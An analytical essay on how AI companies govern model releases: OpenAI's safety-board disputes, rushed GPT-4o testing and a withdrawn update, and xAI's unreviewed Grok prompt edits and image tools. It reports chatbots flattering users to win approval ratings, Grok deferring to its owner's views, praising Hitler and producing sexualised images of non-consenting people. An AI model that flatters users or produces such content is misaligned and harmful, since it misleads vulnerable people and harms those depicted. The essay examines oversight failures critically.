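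The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one had to go to the safety board before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which seems to mean its use in a product such as Bing. Staff prepared detailed papers on how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. This work included testers attacking the model and, where the companies thought it appropriate, outsiders evaluating it. Microsoft wrote that the safety board had reviewed several models in this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft also ran its own later review before putting a model into a product.

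Microsoft's description of the safety board did not list its members, and it named almost no one as responsible for particular tasks. It also did not explain how the two companies would settle a disagreement, or what would happen if one of them launched without approval. It left room for argument about what needed approval, because it did not make clear whether a trial on a small number of users counted as a first release, or whether a new version of a model the board had already reviewed would cross a threshold.

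The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss Altman but relied on management to report the safety board's decisions. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was a director from 2018 to 2023, testified by video in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described a structure that could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

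### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, months before OpenAI released the model. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the account of the test in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Farrow and Marantz reported that the users did not know what they were testing, that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance.

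If they are right about OpenAI's advice, somebody at OpenAI knew in advance, though not necessarily Altman. The outside directors did not know. McCauley found out when an OpenAI employee stopped her as she left a board meeting and brought up the breach in India. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that the meeting had lasted six hours and that neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the breach.

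There were public signs of the testing in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing of the chatbot to November 2022 and notes that its problems were already evident then. Most people heard of them only in February 2023, when, as Fortune (2023) recounted, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Readers could not have known from this statement that the Indian tests had come to include GPT-4.

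In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had run the test without the safety board's approval. He also alleged that the board, once it found out, did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it.

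The false denial may have been an honest mistake by a spokesman who asked the wrong team. Even so, it suggests that more than a year after the test, Microsoft either had no ready record of which trials the safety board had cleared or did not check it before answering. In its statement for the British summit, Microsoft's passage on Bing's chatbot described several rounds of testing before the "limited release preview" but left out the trial in India.

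Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified about the test in May 2026, in the second week of the trial in Musk's case. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reported that she cited it as an example of OpenAI's shift from research to products. The example is awkward because Microsoft ran the test, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. According to TechCrunch, Campbell thought the test carried little risk but set a bad precedent.

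Both parts of her assessment seem right. GPT-4 could insult and mislead people, but it was probably too weak to cause the large-scale harms that the later safety frameworks cover. The precedent was worse than the test itself, because Microsoft skipped the review and still launched its chatbot in February 2023, with no publicly known penalty. A company that has skipped one review without penalty has less reason to accept the next, when the model may be more dangerous and a rival closer behind.

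Microsoft acted without the agreement of those who shared the decision right. The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors. OpenAI was in a poor position to punish the breach because Microsoft was its largest investor and supplied the computing power to train its models. The safety board could bind Microsoft only as long as Microsoft was willing to wait for the board's decision.

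### Three enhancements and one approval

At about the same time, Hagey reported, Altman told the directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the papers and found that only one had been approved.

On this account, two of the enhancements had no sign-off, regardless of what anyone had agreed in conversation. It is less clear what Altman did wrong. A chief executive who briefs directors on dozens of matters in an afternoon could confuse an enhancement still under review with one that had passed review. The dispute was also about what the directors heard, and it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI launched anything without review.

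Even an honest mistake would have damaged the directors' oversight nearly as much as a lie. They could not ask for the papers behind every statement, and after one check turned up two missing approvals, they had reason to doubt the statements they had not checked. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this left them unable to tell how well those processes were working.

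Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, responded to that interview by citing a review the law firm WilmerHale had done for the company, which concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. This is a weak answer to Toner's complaint, because a director can think a product is safe enough and still object to a chief executive who misreports which reviews it has passed.

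The safety board could easily have sent its decisions straight to the directors. Toner would then not have needed to ask about them, and Altman would have had no chance to get them wrong.

### Murati checks with the lawyer

The third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, citing The Verge).

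Murati had taken the question to Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's most senior lawyers. In a Reuters report that Lenz quotes, she said she had confirmed that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". According to TokenFeed, a news summary site, she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

The reports of her testimony refer only to a new model, and the name GPT-4 Turbo comes from elsewhere in the case. In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called the episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025.

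Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, gave the court a different account when he asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If Murati sent the same model to the safety board, the claim that it had no review is wrong. Her account seems more reliable because she was involved at the time and testified under oath, whereas Molo was stating assumptions for a witness. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

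The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer could not know whether the conduct took place, but the principle is sound. If directors object to a skipped review only when the model turns out to be harmful, executives can skip reviews whenever they feel confident, and people in a hurry to launch usually feel confident.

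By Murati's account, the review went ahead because she asked Kwon about the legal advice. The procedure, as published, did not require her to ask. If she had taken the chief executive's word, as most senior managers usually would, GPT-4 Turbo could have been released without review, and the safety board's members might have assumed that the lawyers had a good reason.

Murati's rank helped her put the question directly to a top lawyer and send the model for review without, it seems, first getting Altman to agree. A junior manager with the same suspicion would have risked much more by checking up on the chief executive. Even Murati may have suffered for her candour on another occasion. A section of Sutskever's memo alleges "subtle retaliation" after she gave Altman feedback, although Sutskever took his evidence from her and did not speak to Diane Yoon, a colleague who had attended some of Murati's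 meetings with Altman.

There may have been an innocent misunderstanding. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model that the safety board had already reviewed, so it was reasonable to ask whether it needed its own full review. Legal advice is also easy to garble in conversation. Murati evidently did not believe it was a misunderstanding, but she could only infer what Altman was thinking.

If Altman did want to avoid the review, his method would matter as much as his aim. An override would have left a record for him to answer for. Citing the legal department made it look as though someone else had already decided and there was nothing to override. A company can guard against this fairly easily by accepting an exemption only when the lawyer who grants it sends it to the reviewers in writing, so that they have little need to judge whether the chief executive is lying, mistaken or right.

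### Altman's answer and the verdict

In 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The safety reviews were a side issue in the case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman defended his honesty on the stand in May 2026, but he seems to have given no specific public answer to Murati's claim about the legal department. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI's general answer was that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. That is a fair point about Musk, but Murati did not bring the case. She does have her own interest, since she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

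OpenAI's lawyers were more effective when they questioned Sutskever. Eddy got him to agree that every screenshot in the section on the safety board had come from Murati, and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He had believed what Murati told him. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, Sutskever said he thought he knew at the time, but in hindsight he had not. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

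For this episode, Sutskever's memo is mostly Murati's evidence at second hand, so it does little to corroborate her testimony. Kwon could best confirm or contradict her, and his messages from the time would be better evidence than anyone's memory of them in 2026.

A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Altman in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later, Musk lost a second case against the company (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). A verdict for either side in the jury trial would not have settled whether Altman misled Murati, because the jurors had to decide whether OpenAI and its leaders had wronged Musk. They could have believed everything Murati said and still have found against Musk.

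### The dismissal that did not last

By late 2023 the outside directors had caught or suspected several inaccuracies. On 17 November, eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, they used their strongest sanction and dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". McCauley later testified that the directors had been worried about lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from the company's senior leaders.

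Sutskever secretly sent his memo to the outside directors by disappearing email and did not copy in Altman. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not considered it feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. So by his account, for much of 2023 the directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive but were unlikely to use it.

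Secrecy also left the directors badly prepared. Sutskever's memo suggested people the directors might interview, but he could not recall them discussing this. He told Eddy that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive. When she began working to bring Altman back, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. By Sutskever's account, they also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but the talks ended almost immediately. Altman returned as chief executive five days after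 his dismissal, with a reconstituted board.

Murati helped restore Altman after supplying much of the evidence against him. When he texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore him. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that she was the one who decided it. Both accounts are consistent with Murati thinking that Altman had misled her and that the company could not survive without him. The review of GPT-4 Turbo and the directors' case for dismissal had both depended heavily on her, but the directors had not secured her support for what would follow the dismissal.

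The directors had formal authority over Altman's job, but the employees and Microsoft had most of the real authority. Once Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and the staff, the directors could keep him out only by accepting the probable loss of the company. Sutskever testified that the executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That may have been a defensible reading of a non-profit's duties, but few people at the company welcomed it.

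A different board might have made the dismissal last. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman's new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary, but Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process. Directors who had interviewed the witnesses and given the staff a specific explanation might have kept more of them from leaving.

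Dismissing the chief executive would have been a clumsy way to enforce a safety review, even if the board had prepared well. It is hard to justify removing the head of a successful company over just a missing approval, an unreported test in India or a wrong statement about legal advice. The directors had no smaller penalty in regular use, so they let such complaints build up until they acted on all of them at once. By then OpenAI's survival was at stake, and the dispute was hardly about the safety board's approvals anymore. Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

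## GPT-4o: a compressed safety test and an overruled warning, 2024–2025

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, its first major model after Altman's return, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, which left the final decision to Altman or his delegate. Nearly a year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some of its testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days. Nobody seems to have skipped a required check either time, but the reviewers had little influence over the outcome.

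### A week of tests before the launch

OpenAI's Preparedness team had one week to test GPT-4o, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

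*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune, gives a similar account. An anonymous source put the testing time at nine days and said that people had worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded with Murati, then still chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change. The sources said that OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, due to open on 14 May. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

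Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, as it had promised the White House, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She said it would allow more time in future.

An anonymous member of the Preparedness team gave the Post a more detailed defence. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. The team member said the week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

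Several lawsuits now make stronger claims than the Post and Fortune did. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Florida makes much the same allegation in a suit quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Post attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders without naming any of them, and Fortune reported that Murati refused the extra time.

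The claim about months of testing is also too simple. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) says that more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. The single week was for the Preparedness tests, which look for catastrophic risks. Some outside testing continued for about six weeks after the launch, but its last phase covered the advanced voice feature, apparently one of the features OpenAI had held back.

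### How a launch date moves authority

The framework gave the reviewers no say over the launch date, which determined much of what they could do. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and that if it has one, the testers have a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. After seven days without a discovery, the chance that the model has a flaw is

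(0.2 × 0.9⁷) / (0.2 × 0.9⁷ + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

After 30 such days it is about 1%. Suppose also that releasing a flawed model would cost the company 20, in some common unit. The expected loss from launching after a week is then about 2.1, and another 23 days of testing would cut it to about 0.2, so the extra testing is worth about 1.9. The company should wait if a delay costs 1, but it will launch if it has to do so before a rival's event and missing that deadline costs 4.

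The testers and their results are the same in both cases, and nobody has overruled anyone. Whoever chose the date decided how much the reviewers could find out and how hard it would be to act on their findings. Aghion and Tirole expect real authority to shift in this way when a decision is urgent.

OpenAI had a fallback that should have helped. According to the Preparedness team member, company leaders including Murati agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new one produced alarming results. OpenAI could then reject the new version without missing the launch date. If the earlier version was nearly as impressive, choosing it might mean a loss of 1 instead of 4, which would make caution worthwhile again.

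But the plan, as described, was for alarming results. It does not seem to have covered unfinished or hard-to-interpret tests, which a rushed week is more likely to produce. Kahn and colleagues' source said that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A company could avoid the problem by starting the review period when testers receive the final model, and announcing a launch date only afterwards.

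The same source said that a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. In the system card it published about twelve weeks after the launch, OpenAI rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other three risk categories as low.

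OpenAI may well be right about the flaw. But before the launch, a doubtful "high" score would have been a good reason to wait a few days and check the method, whereas after the launch the score had to be strong enough to justify withdrawing a product that millions of people were using. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, but this is weak evidence about persuasion, because people who have been talked into something often don't know it.

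An early test of OpenAI's promise to allow more time was o1, a reasoning model it released in September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors, and that the company overruled many of Murati's teams, who thought the model was not ready. Staff were still refining o1's responses after the launch, work they would normally have finished first. The board's Safety and Security Committee backed the release, with two of its members, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, saying that it had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Even so, the complaint about haste had returned within four months.

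### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The model had become sycophantic, trying to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful".

The best source on the decision is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review OpenAI published a week after the rollout. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The review describes four main kinds of check.

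| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results "generally looked good" |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model at length | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No result that blocked the launch |
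| A/B tests | A small number of users trying the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that research had not become part of the release process.

The A/B tests were also a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this signal helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B tests measured these ratings too, among other things, so a model trained partly to win approval did well on them. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because their job was to judge the model's behaviour, whether or not users enjoyed it.

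OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

### Who made the call

The review uses "we" throughout and names nobody. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. His team had come to treat how often people returned to the chatbot as an important measure, and four employees said that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day.

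A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team had found that HH seemed off, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts may describe the same remarks, since over-the-top validation could be seen as a matter of style, but the warning seems much more specific in the Times account.

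Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the metrics took priority "when decision time came", but did not say who decided. Turley, who oversaw the update, is an obvious candidate, but he may not have had the final say. Altman announced the release on X and praised the model's improved personality, which shows that he endorsed the update but not whether he knew of the testers' doubts. Records of the decision may exist. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI that June for documents on sycophancy and other subjects.

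OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, completing the reversal about five days after the first users received it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback only partly undid the sycophantic updates. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It would be wrong to blame these cases on HH alone, because it was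 available to everyone for only a few days, while the restored version remained the default for months.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems would become grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and list known limitations when it announced updates, even small ones.

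These changes are sensible, and the new grounds for blocking a launch directly address the failure. But OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval. If the head of ChatGPT gives it, the person weighing the testers' unease will also be responsible for the usage figures. A rule requiring the Model Behavior team's agreement would have been stronger and easier for outsiders to check.

There is some evidence that OpenAI acted on the lesson. It sped up its work on sycophancy tests. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

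Evidence that anyone used the power to block a launch is harder to find. OpenAI does not seem to have named any launch that it stopped in 2025 over the model's behaviour, and its known cancellation of a release came in 2026. Outsiders might not hear of such a case, because a team can quietly drop one candidate model and ship another.

Commercial pressure returned in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman later called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped cause the trouble in April. Such data can be useful if something else keeps it in check, so this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it suggests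 that Model Behavior's next objection would meet strong resistance.

### Freelancing or a bad call?

The case for calling the 2024 launch executive freelancing is that leaders chose a date and planned a party before the reviewers had any results, so the review had little chance of changing the decision. In April 2025, people with a stake in ChatGPT's growth preferred the evidence that favoured growth. In both cases, the staff with the most specific knowledge of the model had the least say.

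However, OpenAI had not given its reviewers any right to decide on a launch. The Safety Advisory Group only advised, and before May 2025 the Model Behavior team's doubts were not formal grounds for stopping a launch. The evidence in April was also mixed, and many competent managers would have trusted favourable test results over a colleague's feeling that something was off. OpenAI reversed the decision within days and published an unusually frank explanation.

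Both decisions appear to have been made by people entitled to make them, but the April 2025 decision was a worse mistake than OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so another week of testing would probably have done it little harm, and the testers were worried about a problem that its other checks could not measure. The 2024 decision is harder to judge, because the model seems to have been safe enough by the framework's standards and the launch date had real commercial value.

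The lawsuits might change the account of who did what in 2024 without showing that Altman was freelancing. Even if Florida proved that he personally refused the testers more time, he would have been entitled to refuse it. It would be freelancing if he had first agreed to let the reviewers set the date and then announced one without them, but none of these accounts alleges that.

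## Grok: changes made outside review at xAI, 2025–2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, is built into his social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message, caused some of xAI's worst incidents. OpenAI edited the same kind of text when it needed to tone down its flattering version of GPT-4o overnight.

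### Why a prompt edit escapes review

A system prompt is ordinary text that the company's software places before each conversation, and the model treats it as background to whatever the user asks. If an engineer adds a sentence to the prompt, replies to all users can follow it within a minute. Nobody has to train a new model, so there is no model release for a committee to review.

Most published safety frameworks are of little help here, because an instruction to slant answers about a politician involves neither a new model nor a jump in dangerous capabilities. xAI's framework is vague even about who approves a release.

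OpenAI's repair showed that there are good reasons to keep edits quick. A company could let any engineer on duty remove a harmful instruction at once and still require a second person to approve a new one. The approval would add a few minutes per edit.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI reversed the edit once users reported it.

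If Babuschkin was right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and the only effective check was that users could read the prompt. Blaming the employee's background seems irrelevant, because a second approver would have caught the line whoever wrote it.

A cruder edit followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began answering dozens of posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were unrelated (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). The replies went on for several hours. In a statement reprinted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt early that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's "internal policies and core values".

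This time xAI did claim to have had a review process, which the person had got around. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the controls xAI then promised:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
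- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The South African theme made some people suspect Musk, who grew up there. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalled long-standing questions about whether he or his lieutenants meddled with Grok's answers, but noted that Grok had often contradicted his politics. No public evidence ties him to the May edit. But xAI did not name the person responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether a junior engineer evaded the review on their own initiative or on orders from someone senior.

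### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Four days later it was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

xAI traced the posts to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. By its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, the update was to code "upstream" of the chatbot and brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company apologised, deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

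xAI's own investigation attributed the problem to its code, while Musk emphasised the role of users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users can provoke a chatbot. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalled that people on Twitter had baited Microsoft's Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. xAI did not say who had written or approved the Grok update, and it did not call this one unauthorised.

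On 12 July, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". By his account, the owner was personally working on text that xAI had promised two months earlier to protect with extra checks. It isn't sinister for a founder to help with an emergency repair, but nothing in the post suggests that he needed anyone's approval.

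When users asked Grok 4, a new model released that week, for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI disclosed this and added an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis. Willison (2025) could link to the exact change on GitHub, so the promise to publish prompts worked as intended on this occasion. Apparently nobody had told Grok to consult Musk's opinions, so a review that looked only at prompt edits would have missed the behaviour.

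### The image edits

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph by asking Grok. Late that month users began asking it to undress people, mostly women who had not consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

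AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined a random sample of more than 20,000 Grok images from the week to 1 January. Among the images showing people, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Both figures are outside estimates, and apparent age is hard to judge, but the two groups found the same pattern.

Management seems to have known about the risks of the launch. Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters offered little protection because they mostly worked by matching images against a database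 of known abuse images, which would not include a newly edited photograph.

Decision rights were also fragmented. Staff at X found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact, and xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. One worker on the image generator had seen requests to "undress" people since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time, so the company had several months to learn what the tool would do. None of these accounts mentions a reviewer who could have delayed the launch.

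X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X threatened users with suspension and legal consequences but offered no apology for how Grok worked. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that on 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app stayed free. On 14 January the company said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app.

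That leaves a poor record for the controls of May 2025.

| Promise | July 2025 posts | Image edits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompts | Old instructions came in through other code | Virginia says that the published prompts were themselves permissive |
| Review every employee's prompt change | xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update | No sign that anyone evaded a review |
| Monitor answers around the clock | 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot | More than two weeks before X blocked the edits |

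In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Virginia's attorney general alleges that the published prompts included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). If the allegation is right, publishing the prompts gave the state useful evidence but didn't change the product. The company can keep a line in a prompt even if readers complain about it.

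The review of employees' edits may have worked well, since xAI does not seem to have reported another rogue edit after May. But it was a control on employees, and by the winter the complaints were about what the company's leaders wanted.

### What Musk is said to have ordered

Most of the evidence about Musk's own role comes from unnamed people. A source with knowledge of xAI told CNN's Gold (*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*) that Musk had pushed back against guardrails and had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". The same source said that at a meeting some weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around then, three senior safety and model behaviour staff announced they were leaving, though Gold does not report that the meeting was the reason. A second source said staff had raised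 concerns about Grok's content with Musk himself.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe the commercial motive. Two people told them that Musk, after leaving his government role in May 2025, championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Over the same months, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material and released a flirtatious companion called Ani, which it instructed to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Workers who had previously skipped sexual content to avoid teaching it to the model began labelling it.

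Two further accounts need more caution. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok users had targeted and who is in a custody dispute with Musk, said he used to show her his messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based", roughly meaning less politically correct. A former employee told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*).

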